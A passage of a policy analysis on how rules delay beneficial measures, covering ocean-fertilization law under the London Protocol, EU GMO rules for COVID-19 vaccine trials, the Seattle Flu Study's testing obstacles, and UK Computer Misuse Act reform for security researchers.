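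In 2007 a US company called Planktos planned to fertilize part of the ocean and sell carbon credits for the carbon dioxide that the plankton absorbed. The project never happened, but it led governments to look at the practice, according to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (marine carbon dioxide removal). Both treaties define dumping as the deliberate disposal of "waste or other matter" at sea, which can include iron tipped from a ship.

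In 2008 the parties resolved that countries should allow ocean fertilization only as legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding which projects qualify. The 2013 amendment would make this restriction legally binding. It would ban every technique on a new list, except for uses that the list allows countries to permit. So far the list contains only ocean fertilization, which countries could permit for research.

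Ocean fertilization is a weaker example of existing rules blocking a later measure than carbon storage is, because governments wrote the restrictions on fertilization with it in mind, whereas the Protocol's drafters had overlooked storage.

| | Export of carbon dioxide for storage | Ocean fertilization |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment adopted | 2009 | 2013 |
| What it would do | Loosen a ban | Make a restriction binding |
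| Acceptances by late 2025 | 15 | 9 |
| Acceptances needed | 37 of 55 | 37 of 55 |
| What countries use meanwhile | Provisional application | Resolutions of 2008 and 2010, and some national laws |

The threshold delays both amendments, which keeps the Protocol stricter about carbon storage than its parties agreed in 2009 that it should be, and looser about fertilization than they agreed in 2013. People who think fertilization is dangerous therefore have as much reason to object to the threshold as people who want to store carbon.

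The few acceptances of the 2013 amendment also come mostly from countries outside the regions where most fertilization is proposed. Six of the nine countries that have accepted it belong to OSPAR, the body through which European governments protect the north-east Atlantic. OSPAR's *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and researchers mostly propose fertilization for the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific, where the water is rich in most nutrients but grows little plankton. OSPAR's waters include no such regions.

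Meanwhile the 2013 amendment is becoming outdated. Companies have taken up other methods, such as adding alkaline minerals so that seawater absorbs more carbon dioxide, or sinking seaweed in the deep ocean. The parties have discussed adding these to the list, but they disagree about whether they can change an amendment that is not in force. In 2024 Britain argued that changing it before it is in force would cause confusion and might discourage further acceptances. Finland objected to starting again with a new amendment, because countries that had accepted the old one would have to revise their approvals. The Netherlands saw no problem with adding to the existing text.

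### How a researcher gets a trial approved

The 2013 amendment sets out a procedure for fertilization trials, with four requirements for researchers, and the Netherlands has already written it into national law.

1. Show that the trial is research. It must add to scientific knowledge and use an accepted method, and other scientists must review the plan before the trial starts. The researcher must have the money to finish and must promise to publish the data and results. Commercial interests may not influence the design, and nobody may profit directly from the experiment. Selling carbon credits is therefore out, although the researcher can pay for services and may later earn money from a patent.
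2. Assess the environmental effects. The application describes the site, the material, its contaminants, the likely effects and what scientists do not know about them. It also needs a plan for monitoring the water and limiting any damage. The 2010 framework, which guides this work, runs to about 40 pages.
3. Consult the people and countries that the trial might affect. They can put their case before the authority decides, and an affected country can ask for a review by independent international experts.
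4. Obtain a permit from the national authority, then monitor the trial and report on it as the permit requires.

Elsewhere, approval depends on national law. Germany bans all such interventions in the ocean, known as marine geoengineering, except fertilization research, and is revising its law to allow research on other methods. Britain applies its existing marine rules according to the risk and requires that a project can be stopped immediately if it endangers the environment.

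This is a lot of work for a small experiment, but a careful scientist would do much of it anyway. The consultation and the ban on profit are the requirements most likely to stop a trial that would otherwise go ahead.

### Whether fertilization would work

Blackford and colleagues agree with supporters of fertilization that adding iron makes plankton grow in parts of the ocean that lack it. The dispute is about what happens to the carbon the plankton absorb. When animals eat the plankton, or the plankton rot near the surface, much of the carbon dioxide returns to the water and can escape into the air. Fertilization helps the climate only if enough carbon sinks into the deep ocean and stays there for centuries. Blackford and colleagues conclude that researchers have not generally observed an increase in the carbon sinking into the deep ocean.

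They also describe possible damage far from the site. Fertilization could redistribute nutrients across large areas of ocean and lower oxygen levels in deeper water. It could also reduce biomass in the tropics, which would hurt fisheries there. A trial that finds healthy plankton around the ship would not rule out these effects.

Toro (2026), in *Natural experiments prove phytoplankton carbon removal works*, argues that natural events have already shown that ocean fertilization removes carbon. Desert dust, volcanic ash, wildfire smoke and icebergs all add minerals to the sea, and satellites and research ships have recorded the plankton blooms that follow. Toro is an advocate, and his evidence is strongest for the undisputed point that added minerals cause blooms. Satellites that measure the sea's colour can detect a bloom but not how much carbon reaches the bottom. Samples from ships can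 help measure that, but a short natural event is still a poor guide to the effects of fertilizing the same waters every year.

The better argument for fertilization is that the world may need it. IPCC scenarios that meet the Paris climate goals require removing 7 to 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, on top of cutting emissions. Current methods remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, all on land, and mostly store the carbon in forms that may not last. If fertilization could supply even a small part of the difference, the benefit would be large. But the need for more removal is not evidence that fertilization can provide it, and other methods might provide it more safely.

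IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, which the parties issued in 2025, quotes the latest findings of GESAMP, the group of scientists that advises the UN on the marine environment. GESAMP found that some methods of removing carbon with the ocean may store it durably, but that they are at an early stage, would need large areas of ocean if used at scale and may be hard to verify. It wants further legitimate research. The parties had already said in 2023 that countries should defer all marine geoengineering except such research, according to IMO's *45th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention*.

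Whether fertilization works is too uncertain to justify large-scale use, so a rule that forbids deployment but permits trials is close to what a cautious person would choose on this evidence. The HOME Alliance, a coalition that campaigns against geoengineering, goes further. In a briefing for the November 2026 climate talks, it warns of irreversible damage to ocean ecosystems and asks governments to uphold what it calls a de facto moratorium on all climate geoengineering under the UN's biodiversity treaty (HOME Alliance, 2026). But if governments also refused trials, they would have no better evidence in ten years than they have now.

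### Whether the research rules are too strict

Romany Webb, the legal scholar who wrote the Columbia article, thinks the parties have been too one-sided. She writes that at least some of them suggested at earlier meetings that only the risks of marine geoengineering should count. In 2024 Germany asked the parties to consider the benefits too, and France and Greenpeace International, an observer, supported the request. The London Convention and London Protocol Parties' *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* that year mentioned both "risks to the marine environment and potential benefits for mitigating climate change".

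Webb calls this highly significant, but it may be less so because the 2025 statement does not repeat the phrase about benefits. A pollution treaty will always be better suited to assessing pollution than benefits, but the research exemption at least lets governments find out what the benefits are.

The ban on profit is harder to judge. According to OSPAR's report, more than fifty start-ups worldwide want to use the ocean to remove carbon, about twice as many as in 2020. Many already sell carbon credits, or take advance payment for them, while still testing whether their method works. Such a company has a reason to run a large operation, call it an experiment and report that it succeeded. The ban excludes these projects, much as the 2006 conditions exclude companies that would hide other waste in their carbon dioxide.

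But the condition also excludes money that could pay for useful trials. In November 2024 the US government's research strategy for the field said that private funding "plays a key role" and that companies attract investors partly by promising future credits. Germany told the parties the same month that commercial deployment was not justifiable at this stage. Publicly funded trials avoid the conflict, and governments that want the ban on profit have some duty to fund them.

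In 2025 the parties asked a working group to agree on what the clause about financial gain means. Marine geoengineering took up more of that year's meeting than any other subject, and many delegations worried that private projects were going ahead without permits or without sharing their results.

In October 2026 the IMO adopted frameworks for assessing research into ocean fertilization, alkaline minerals and the sinking of plant matter, according to BusinessGreen's *IMO adopts new marine geoengineering frameworks* (2026). A month earlier, an international coalition of scientists published shared principles for research on iron in the ocean. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research* (2026) describes them as a way to improve transparency and set common standards.

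## Biosafety and testing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic

Some of the COVID-19 vaccines in trials in 2020 fell under the European Union's law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The European Commission, the EU's executive, feared that the law would delay those trials and proposed suspending part of it. The EU did so 31 days later. By contrast, after 17 years the London Protocol's 2009 amendment still lacks the acceptances it needs.

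A few months earlier, US rules on research and medical tests had held back a Seattle team that wanted to check its stock of nasal swabs for the virus. The two blocked measures were ways of finding out whether a vaccine worked and whether the virus had arrived.

### How a vaccine came to count as a modified organism

Two EU directives govern work with GMOs, and each member state applies them through its own legislation. Directive 2001/18/EC covers deliberate release into the environment. Anyone who wants to release a GMO for a purpose other than selling it, such as a field trial of a new crop, must first get written consent from the national authority. The application includes an environmental risk assessment and a technical dossier. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of modified micro-organisms, for example in a laboratory, and requires users to assess the risks to people and the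 environment case by case.

The 2001 directive defines a GMO as any organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been changed in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. The definition depends on how the organism was produced, so it covers harmless organisms as well as dangerous ones.

Viral vector vaccines meet the directives' definition of a genetically modified organism. To make one, developers take a virus such as an adenovirus, a common cause of colds, and usually remove genes it needs to multiply. They then insert a gene for a coronavirus protein. The altered virus carries that gene into the recipient's cells, which make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. mRNA vaccines, which deliver their genetic instructions in tiny droplets of fat, contain no organism, so the directives did not apply to them.

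The GMO framework dates from the 1990s, and its drafters had mainly plants in mind, according to the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff document supporting the bill of the same name. A modified crop can cross with wild relatives, and its pollen cannot be recovered once released. Some vaccines carry a similar risk. The weakened live virus in oral polio vaccine has occasionally spread from person to person and regained the ability to paralyse. A virus that cannot multiply is far less likely to spread, but its developer still had to go through the GMO procedure before a trial.

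### Why trials in several countries were the main difficulty

During a trial, staff transport, store and inject the vaccine and dispose of what is left, and either directive may apply to each step. Some member states treated trials as deliberate release, others treated them as contained use, some decided case by case, and some applied both directives to different parts of the same trial. In some states a developer could submit a single application for the trial and the GMO, but in others it had to apply to separate authorities. The required contents of the dossier also varied. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/1043* (2020), the law that suspended these requirements, records that national authorities had tried and failed to streamline the process informally.

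Vaccine developers had good reasons to run trials in several countries. The European Parliament's *Parliament to allow COVID-19 vaccines to be developed more quickly* mentions the need to represent the populations who would receive the vaccine and to produce robust data. But each additional country adds another possible delay. If five authorities each have an 80% chance of answering within two months, independently of one another, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The developer can start wherever it has permission, but will recruit volunteers more slowly.

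A trial in one country could start quickly even under the GMO directives. Oxford University began testing its viral vector vaccine on volunteers in Britain on 23 April 2020, almost three months before the EU suspended any of these rules. Britain had left the EU but still applied EU law during a transition period. This suggests that inconsistency between countries was a bigger obstacle than the assessment itself, although a single trial that every official wanted to succeed is not a fair sample.

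### What the EU suspended and what it kept

The Commission proposed a derogation, a temporary legal permission to depart from a rule, for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments only.

| Stage | What the EU suspended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Nothing | The contained-use rules |
| Clinical trial | Environmental risk assessment and GMO consent before the trial | Authorisation of the trial, ethical standards, and a duty to limit foreseeable environmental harm |
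| Emergency use before approval | Environmental risk assessment and GMO consent | A duty on member states to limit foreseeable environmental harm "where feasible" |
| Application for general sale | Proof of GMO consent for the earlier trial | Environmental assessment by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) |

The derogation postponed a vaccine's environmental assessment until the developer applied to sell it, so a vaccine that failed in trials would never undergo one, even though volunteers had already received it.

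The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) argues that trials expose the environment very little because they involve few patients and small amounts of medicine in a highly controlled setting. Hospitals also know how to handle hazardous biological waste. This describes a small trial of a treatment on a hospital ward well, but it fits a late vaccine trial less well, since tens of thousands of volunteers may receive an injection and go home.

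The Commission defended the derogation for emergency use differently, because such use could expose even more people. EU medicines law already let governments supply unapproved medicines in an emergency, so the Commission argued that lawmakers had accepted incomplete knowledge of the risks, including risks to the environment. Requiring GMO consent as well would defeat the purpose of allowing emergency supply. Some member states had doubted whether the exemption in medicines law also covered GMO consent, and might therefore have held back a vaccine that they could lawfully have supplied. The derogation removed that doubt, but only for COVID-19.

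### A fast start and a slow finish

The Commission published its proposal on 17 June 2020. Parliament adopted it on 10 July under its urgent procedure, by 505 votes to 67 with 109 abstentions, and the law took effect on 18 July. To save time, the Commission skipped a public consultation and an impact assessment, and lawmakers waived the eight weeks that national parliaments normally have to comment. *Update regulation for COVID-19 clinical trials conducted with medicinal products* (San Martin and Sideri, 2020) notes that the text passed without amendment despite concerns from some member states.

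The EU lifted the requirement 129 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The Commission took 98 of those days to propose the change. An emergency provision already in the law could have saved most of the 129 days.

The derogation applied for as long as the WHO declared COVID-19 a pandemic, or the Commission formally recognised a public health emergency. The WHO declared its international emergency over on 5 May 2023. The European Commission's *Notice from the Commission on the fulfilment of the conditions* (2024) appeared ten months later, on 6 March 2024. Any trial authorised before the notice, including during those ten months, could continue without a GMO assessment, and its sponsor could use the results to seek approval.

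The trigger was also a little unclear. The regulation referred to a pandemic, but the WHO had ended an "emergency of international concern", a separate label that it had applied six weeks before it called COVID-19 a pandemic. The Commission treated the end of the emergency as the trigger. The ambiguity does not seem to have harmed anyone, but a company planning a trial in the summer of 2023 could reasonably have wondered which rules applied.

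### Whether the derogation helped

The EU did not measure how much delay the derogation avoided or whether it caused environmental harm. The regulation did not require anyone to count the trials that used the derogation, estimate the time they saved or look for modified viruses outside them. The 2020 proposal contained no estimate of how long GMO approval took, and the notice that ended the derogation contained no results. The notice also mentioned no environmental damage, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because nobody had a duty to check.

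The derogation contributed little to the first vaccines that reached Europeans. The EU first approved the mRNA vaccines from BioNTech and Pfizer in December 2020 and from Moderna in January 2021, which the GMO directives did not cover. It then approved the viral vector vaccines from AstraZeneca later in January and from Janssen in March. AstraZeneca's application relied on trials in Britain, Brazil and South Africa, and Janssen's main trial took place in the United States, South Africa and Latin America.

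The available evidence does not show whether EU rules drove those trials away, as supporters of the derogation could argue. Developers also look for places where many people are catching the disease, because a trial there produces results sooner, and some had chosen their sites before July.

The derogation was still a reasonable bet. In the terms of the earlier calculation, h was small because the virus could not multiply, and e was small because of the tight limits on who could use the exception. The benefit, L, was the illness that earlier trial results would have prevented, which is much less than the pandemic's whole toll. Getting those results even a few days earlier could have been worth the small environmental risk if a viral vector vaccine had turned out to be the only one that worked, and in July 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work.

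### The permanent reforms

When the derogation ended, the national procedures applied again to COVID-19 products. They had applied throughout to other medicines, such as gene therapies, which often use modified viruses to carry a working gene into a patient's cells.

In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a revision of medicines law that will replace the separate national environmental risk assessments with a single one for all trial medicines that contain GMOs, including vaccines. The company or institution running a trial will submit the assessment through the EU's trials portal, and the EMA's medicines committee will judge it for every country. The annexes to the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026) give two different start dates, mid-2028 and the end of 2028.

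The Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed the same month, would go further by dropping the trial-stage environmental assessment for four categories of advanced therapy that pose little or no risk, such as those using viruses that cannot multiply. The sponsor would instead explain in a declaration why its product qualifies, and the EMA's committee would check it. A full assessment would still be required before general sale.

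This exemption would not have covered the vaccines that led to the 2020 derogation. Advanced therapies are gene therapies, cell therapies and engineered tissues, and EU law does not count vaccines against infectious diseases among them. For the next pandemic, the Act instead provides a fast-track procedure for trials in several countries. It would apply automatically once the EU recognised a serious cross-border threat to health, and the Commission could set criteria for using it while a threat was still emerging.

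The Act would also shorten the deadlines for trials of every kind. The maximum would fall from 106 days to 75 when the authorities ask for more information, and from 75 to 47 when they don't. It would tighten other rules by adding safeguards against the misuse of synthetic DNA. According to Commission staff, only 69 of more than 700 suppliers worldwide are known to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

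### What the figures on trial delays show

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that authorising a trial in several EU countries takes an average of 113 days, while most competing regions decide within 60. The 2026 staff document reports 100 to 120 days in the EU and about 30 to 60 in the United States and China. These figures cover all kinds of medicines, most of which contain no GMOs, so they measure how slow the whole system is.

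According to the staff document, developers of gene therapies that contain GMOs can wait up to 50 days longer than developers of conventional medicines. The extra days come from the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which gives authorities more time to examine any advanced therapy, whether or not it contains GMOs, so repealing both GMO directives would not remove the delay. The Biotech Act would remove the extra days separately.

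The Commission also points to Europe's shrinking share of the world's trials. According to the pharmaceutical industry's European federation, the share fell from 18% in 2013 to 9% in 2023, while the worldwide total grew from about 13,000 trials to 22,000. That is roughly 2,340 European trials in 2013 and 1,980 in 2023. If Europe had kept running 2,340, its share would still have dropped below 11%, so most of the decline comes from growth elsewhere, above all in China.

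Industry estimates that the GMO exemption itself would save only 0.15 to 0.3 of a working year per application, or about two to four months of one person's time. The developer would still have to produce the underlying safety data. Staff say they cannot quantify how many more trials the exemption would attract.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts the vast majority of gene therapies from environmental assessment at the trial stage. Many more gene therapy trials take place there than in the EU. The exemption may be part of the reason, but American biopharmaceutical start-ups also received about nine times as much late-stage funding as European ones between 2015 and mid-2025.

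Veterinary medicines that contain GMOs take two to three times as long to approve as those that don't, yet none has ever received a negative opinion because of its genetic modification. The GMO assessment may be adding delay without any benefit. It may also discourage companies from submitting risky products, but approval records cannot show how often that happens.

### Objections to the Biotech Act

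The Commission again skipped an impact assessment when it proposed the Biotech Act, this time citing political urgency, and published its supporting analysis five months later. Skipping the assessment was easier to defend in 2020, when the change was temporary and thousands of people had died. The Biotech Act would be permanent, and its main purpose is to make European biotechnology more competitive. Faster access to treatments is a benefit, but part of the case for the reforms rests on a survey of 48 sponsors, who would gain from looser rules. The Commission forecast that the reforms would increase trials by 10% to 30%, and the upper figure came from that survey.

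National GMO authorities look for environmental harm and have little reason to consider waiting patients. The EMA's committee specialises in medicines and might instead give too little weight to environmental harm. The exemption for low-risk therapies guards against this well because it depends on what the product can do. It is easier for an official to check whether a virus can multiply than whether a company's intentions are good.

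Other critics are concerned with who benefits. In *Key point for consumers Biotech Act I* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC says companies that receive public funding should help make medicines available and affordable.

The Act consists of a regulation, which contains the changes to clinical trials, and a directive on modified micro-organisms sold as products and on the processing of donated organs. Member states agreed their position on the directive in 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*, 2026). They replaced "low-risk" micro-organisms with "eligible for an expedited procedure", to avoid implying that all others were high-risk, and limited a product's first consent to ten years. Parliament still had to settle its own position before the two sides could negotiate. The regulation was also still a proposal when the Commission sent its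 staff analysis to the member states in June.

### The Seattle Flu Study

In the United States, the difficulty was finding out where the virus had spread. The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms since 2018 to learn how flu spreads through a city. When Washington state had the country's first confirmed case of COVID-19 in January 2020, Helen Chu, one of the study's leaders, realized that testing the swabs could show whether the virus was spreading unnoticed. In March, she and her colleagues told The New York Times that state and federal officials had repeatedly rejected the idea.

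| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Laboratory tests confirm the first US case, in a man who had returned from Wuhan |
| 4 February | The FDA authorises a test made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| 25 February | Chu's team begins testing swabs without permission, and soon finds the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently |
| 28 February | The state announces the teenager's case, and federal officials tell the team to stop |
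| 29 February | The FDA lets certified laboratories use tests they have validated themselves while they apply for authorisation |
| 2 March | The university's ethics board decides that the team should test and report its results |
| 9 March | State regulators tell the team to stop until its laboratory has certification |

Three sets of rules stood in the way. The volunteers had agreed to take part in flu research, and consent rules exist to stop scientists from using people's samples however they like. A positive result could also have serious consequences for a volunteer, including isolation and questions about everyone they had met.

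Federal law requires certification for any laboratory that reports results to patients or their doctors. Congress tightened this law in 1988 after journalists exposed laboratories that had missed signs of cervical cancer. Chu's colleagues worked in a research laboratory that lacked this certification.

Hospital laboratories often design their own tests, and the FDA had generally let them do so without review. Once the health secretary declared an emergency on 4 February, laboratories needed the FDA's authorisation for a new coronavirus test. The declaration let the agency approve tests faster than usual, but it added a step for laboratories that would normally have needed no approval.

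### What earlier testing could have found

The rules delayed the Seattle team, but the delay may have done less harm than the dates suggest. Trevor Bedford, a geneticist on the study, and his colleagues later compared virus genomes from Washington state. They concluded that most of the early infections they sampled descended from a single arrival in late January or early February. Tests on January's swabs would probably have missed that outbreak because it had barely begun.

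Permission in early February might have brought the discovery forward by a week or two, or not at all. If the team had tested 300 swabs a week and one in 5,000 people with symptoms had the virus, the chance of finding at least one case in a week would have been about 6%. At one in 500, it would have been about 45%. Even a week would have been valuable because infections were growing fast and officials thought the virus had not begun to spread locally.

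The FDA had good reason to worry about unreliable tests. The CDC's own kits gave faulty results in many state laboratories in February 2020, and because the FDA had authorised no other test, most of the country was left unable to test. That failure is a reason to check tests carefully, but also to have more than one available.

A later episode supports the FDA's caution more strongly. In March the agency let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without reviewing them first. Many proved inaccurate, and in May the FDA began requiring companies to apply for authorisation. If 1% of people have had the virus, and a test detects all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, testing 1,000 people will produce 10 correct positives and about 50 false ones. About five out of six people who test positive will therefore not have had the virus, and some of them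 may take fewer precautions because they believe they have.

The Seattle team's results carried less of this danger because a certified laboratory could repeat any positive test before officials relied on it, as the state's laboratory did with the teenager's sample. The FDA's policy change on 29 February helped only laboratories that were already certified. It did not let research laboratories test on the condition that a certified laboratory confirmed their positive results, so state regulators could still order the Seattle team to stop nine days later.

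## Computer-crime law and waiting periods in the disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers often want to test computers that belong to someone else, whereas the Seattle researchers already had the swabs they wanted to test. British criminal law forbids testing someone else's computer without the owner's permission, even if the researcher only wants to warn the owner about a weakness. Campaigners have been trying to change this law since 2020. A researcher who finds a weakness usually keeps it secret while the software's maker prepares a fix, so users don't learn that they are exposed. This secrecy is mostly a custom, and some programmers had begun to abandon it by the spring of 2026.

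### From finding a flaw to fixing it

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a program should prevent, such as reading another customer's records. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, and a patch is a change to the program that removes it. Most researchers and software makers follow an order called coordinated disclosure:

1. A researcher finds the flaw by reading the program's code, feeding it strange inputs or probing a live website.
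2. The researcher reports it privately to the maker. (If the maker is abroad, export law may require a licence.)
3. The maker confirms that the flaw is real, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a patch.
4. The maker may share the patch privately with organisations that build on its software. For example, one group of developers writes the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, and others such as Debian and Red Hat package it into the "distributions" that people install.
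5. The maker releases the patch and publishes a description of the flaw, usually with an identifying number called a CVE.
6. Users install the patch.

The order matters because almost every step reveals the flaw to more people. If the researcher publishes before a patch exists, attackers can use the flaw and most users can do little about it. If the maker releases a patch without mentioning security, users may put off installing it. The patch also reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. A user who waits a month to install it may therefore be in more danger during that month than before the release.

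### What the Computer Misuse Act forbids

Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990, after two men got into the Duke of Edinburgh's electronic mailbox and the courts ruled that the law on forgery did not cover what they had done. Section 1 of the Act makes it a crime to access a program or data on a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

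The offence does not depend on motive, so someone who enters a hospital's network to warn the hospital commits the same crime as someone looking for patient records to sell. This misclassification is hard to avoid because the two intruders may act identically until one of them sends a warning.

Much security work is still lawful. A company can hire people to attack its own systems, and many system owners publish policies inviting strangers to look for flaws. Researchers can also study a copy of Linux on their own machines without accessing anyone else's.

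The Act mainly puts two kinds of defensive work at risk. One is testing a live system without its owner's consent. The other is threat intelligence, in which researchers access servers used by criminals, probably without permission, to learn whom the criminals are attacking and how. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told MPs in February 2026 that defenders can face legal risk for routine investigative steps, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026). CyberUp is the main group pressing for reform of the Act.

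### Whether researchers hold back

In a 2020 survey by CyberUp, a group that wants the law changed, 80% of security professionals said they were concerned that they might be prosecuted for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The figure does not show whether any of them abandoned work as a result.

Police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after someone wrongly linked his research to WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted computers around the world in 2017. Whittaker told Computer Weekly in 2025 that reform would let him look at things in more detail, which suggests he now stops early. Industry bodies say some British firms route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost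 no one*. That research still gets done, so moving it abroad may hurt British business more than security.

One researcher who had accessed a criminal's network raised the matter with a senior police officer, who said not to worry because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. The law had evidently not deterred this researcher, and the officer may well have been right about the prosecutors. But other researchers told The Record that a company cannot get insurance or instruct its staff based on an informal assurance.

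The Act therefore probably discourages some useful research, but nobody can tell from this evidence how many flaws stayed open as a result. Supporters of reform point to other countries. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman on science and technology, cited the criminal law professor John Child when he told a Commons committee that more favourable laws had made the United States and Israel more resilient (transcript in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*, 2026). The comparison is weak because both countries also have large security industries for other reasons.

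The benefit of reform also depends on how much researchers can already do with permission. British government pilots that used AI on the government's own systems helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A government can authorise tests of its own computers, so the Act need not have blocked this work. In the earlier calculation, L should therefore include only what researchers would find on systems they tested without the owners' permission, plus what they would learn from criminals' servers.

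### The British proposal

Ministers resisted changing the Computer Misuse Act for years. In 2023 Patrick Vallance, then reviewing technology regulation for the government, recommended a public-interest defence for researchers. In January 2025, as science minister, he rejected amendments to the Act because they might create a loophole for criminals. But that December Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised a statutory defence. In February 2026 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons committee that the question was "not whether we will reform the Computer Misuse Act, but simply how".

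In May 2026 the government announced that the reform would be part of a National Security Bill. The Record then reported what people briefed on the plans had told it about the defence:

- It would apply only to scanning systems that are connected to the internet.
- The researcher would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw.
- Only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council could use it.
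- They would have to do the work themselves and could not direct anyone else to do it.

Officials had said that about 300 people held the accreditation. The British security industry employs almost 70,000, so the defence would cover roughly one in 230 of its workers, and none of the students, hobbyists and foreign researchers who also report flaws. Even accredited people would not be protected if they looked inside a system, as the Belfast consultant did. The defence permits only scanning, which is the activity Britain needs least help with, because companies such as Shodan and Censys already scan the whole internet continuously from outside the country.

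The duty to stop is probably the most damaging condition. System owners routinely ask for proof that a flaw is real before they act, and a researcher who has to stop at the first sign of a flaw cannot provide that proof. Suppose L is 100, h is 10 and e is 15, as before, and a report with proof leads to a fix 40% of the time. Allowing the research then does a net 15 units of good. If the duty to stop cuts e to 5 but owners then act on only 10% of reports, allowing the research does a net 5 units of harm.

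The requirement to do the work personally also fits badly with current practice. Senior researchers supervise junior ones, and many researchers now use AI agents that search for flaws autonomously. The Record's sources said the proposal does not address whether a search by an AI agent would count as the accredited person's own work.

### The government's reasons for limits

The government fears that a broad defence would give attackers legal cover. Anyone caught inside a hospital's network could say they were looking for flaws, and prosecutors would have to prove otherwise. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Lord Fuller said even a limited defence risked becoming a "hacker's charter". Lord Katz, the minister who replied, said officials were working on the safeguards with both system owners and security firms (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). By then, officials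 had briefed more than 100 industry figures and other experts.

System owners have a reasonable interest in researchers being accredited. A well-meaning stranger can still crash a machine that controls medical equipment, or see patients' records without permission. Accreditation gives the owner some assurance that the stranger is competent, and gives the police a quick way to check. CyberUp itself accepts part of this argument. Its proposed framework for a defence includes a competence test that considers a researcher's qualifications and professional memberships, according to Computer Weekly.

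But accreditation is a poor test of whether an act was harmless. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that tying protection to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Industry also says that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported that these rules make criminals harder to prosecute. If that is right, e is smaller than the government fears. The American protection is easier to withdraw than a statutory defence, since it rests largely on a 2022 Justice Department policy of not charging people for research done in good faith.

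The Record's sources said the narrow design seemed meant mainly to reduce the government's own legal exposure. They also said officials had acknowledged in meetings that the Act constrained the police and the National Cyber Security Centre. The Centre replied that its activities comply with the law.

The details could still change, as the Home Office told The Record that it was refining the proposal. The government had published no draft when it announced the reform, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. In July 2026, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the bill as forthcoming. That month Britain also got a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who kept the cyber minister in government.

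Two other bills are easy to confuse with this one. The National Security (State Threats) Act, which became law on 8 July 2026, concerns organisations that work for hostile foreign powers (UK Parliament, *National Security (State Threats) Bill*, 2026). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords that summer, puts new security duties on organisations that run essential services. MPs and peers have tried to use it to reform the 1990 Act, so far without success.

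The planned National Security Bill would also give the authorities more power over suspected hackers through Cyber Crime Risk Orders, which could restrict what a person does before any conviction. Police chiefs pressed for the orders in July 2026, citing the prosecution over an attack on London's transport authority (Poireault 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). Because the same bill would loosen the law for researchers, how the law distinguishes them from suspects would matter more.

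### Portugal's exemption

Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025, in the decree that put the EU's network security directive into effect. Under a new article, certain acts of unauthorised access are not punishable because they serve the public interest in cybersecurity, and whether researchers are exempt depends on what they do.

| | British proposal, according to The Record | Portuguese law |
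|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | About 300 accredited British nationals | Anyone who meets the conditions |
| Permitted acts | Scanning | Whatever is necessary and proportionate to identify a flaw |
| On finding a flaw | Stop at once | Report it at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre |

The Portuguese conditions are still strict. Researchers' only aim must be to find flaws that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They may not seek to profit from this work beyond their normal professional pay, which leaves some doubt about whether they may accept the rewards that companies offer to outside researchers who find flaws. They may not interrupt a service, alter or delete data, steal passwords, install malicious software or trick employees into letting them in. They must respect data protection law, keep whatever they obtain confidential,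 and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

The duty to report at once makes it harder for intruders to excuse themselves by claiming good intentions, because someone who invents that excuse after being caught cannot easily produce a report sent beforehand. The duty reduces abuse but does not prevent it, since a dishonest researcher could still report a flaw and also sell it.

The exemption probably doesn't cover threat intelligence, since it is meant for finding flaws and getting them fixed, and a researcher inside a criminal's server doesn't want to tell the owner. It is also too new for anyone to know whether it leads more people to report flaws or whether criminals exploit it. But it shows that a government can write a defence without a list of approved people. CyberUp wants Britain to learn from such reforms. It argues in *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind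 Peer Nations* that the UK's closest equivalent to such a law would be the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

### The 90-day custom

A researcher who finds a flaw, lawfully or not, must decide how long to keep it secret. Software makers often want researchers to wait indefinitely, and some used to leave reported flaws unfixed for years. Some researchers responded by publishing everything immediately, which forced the makers to act but also helped attackers.

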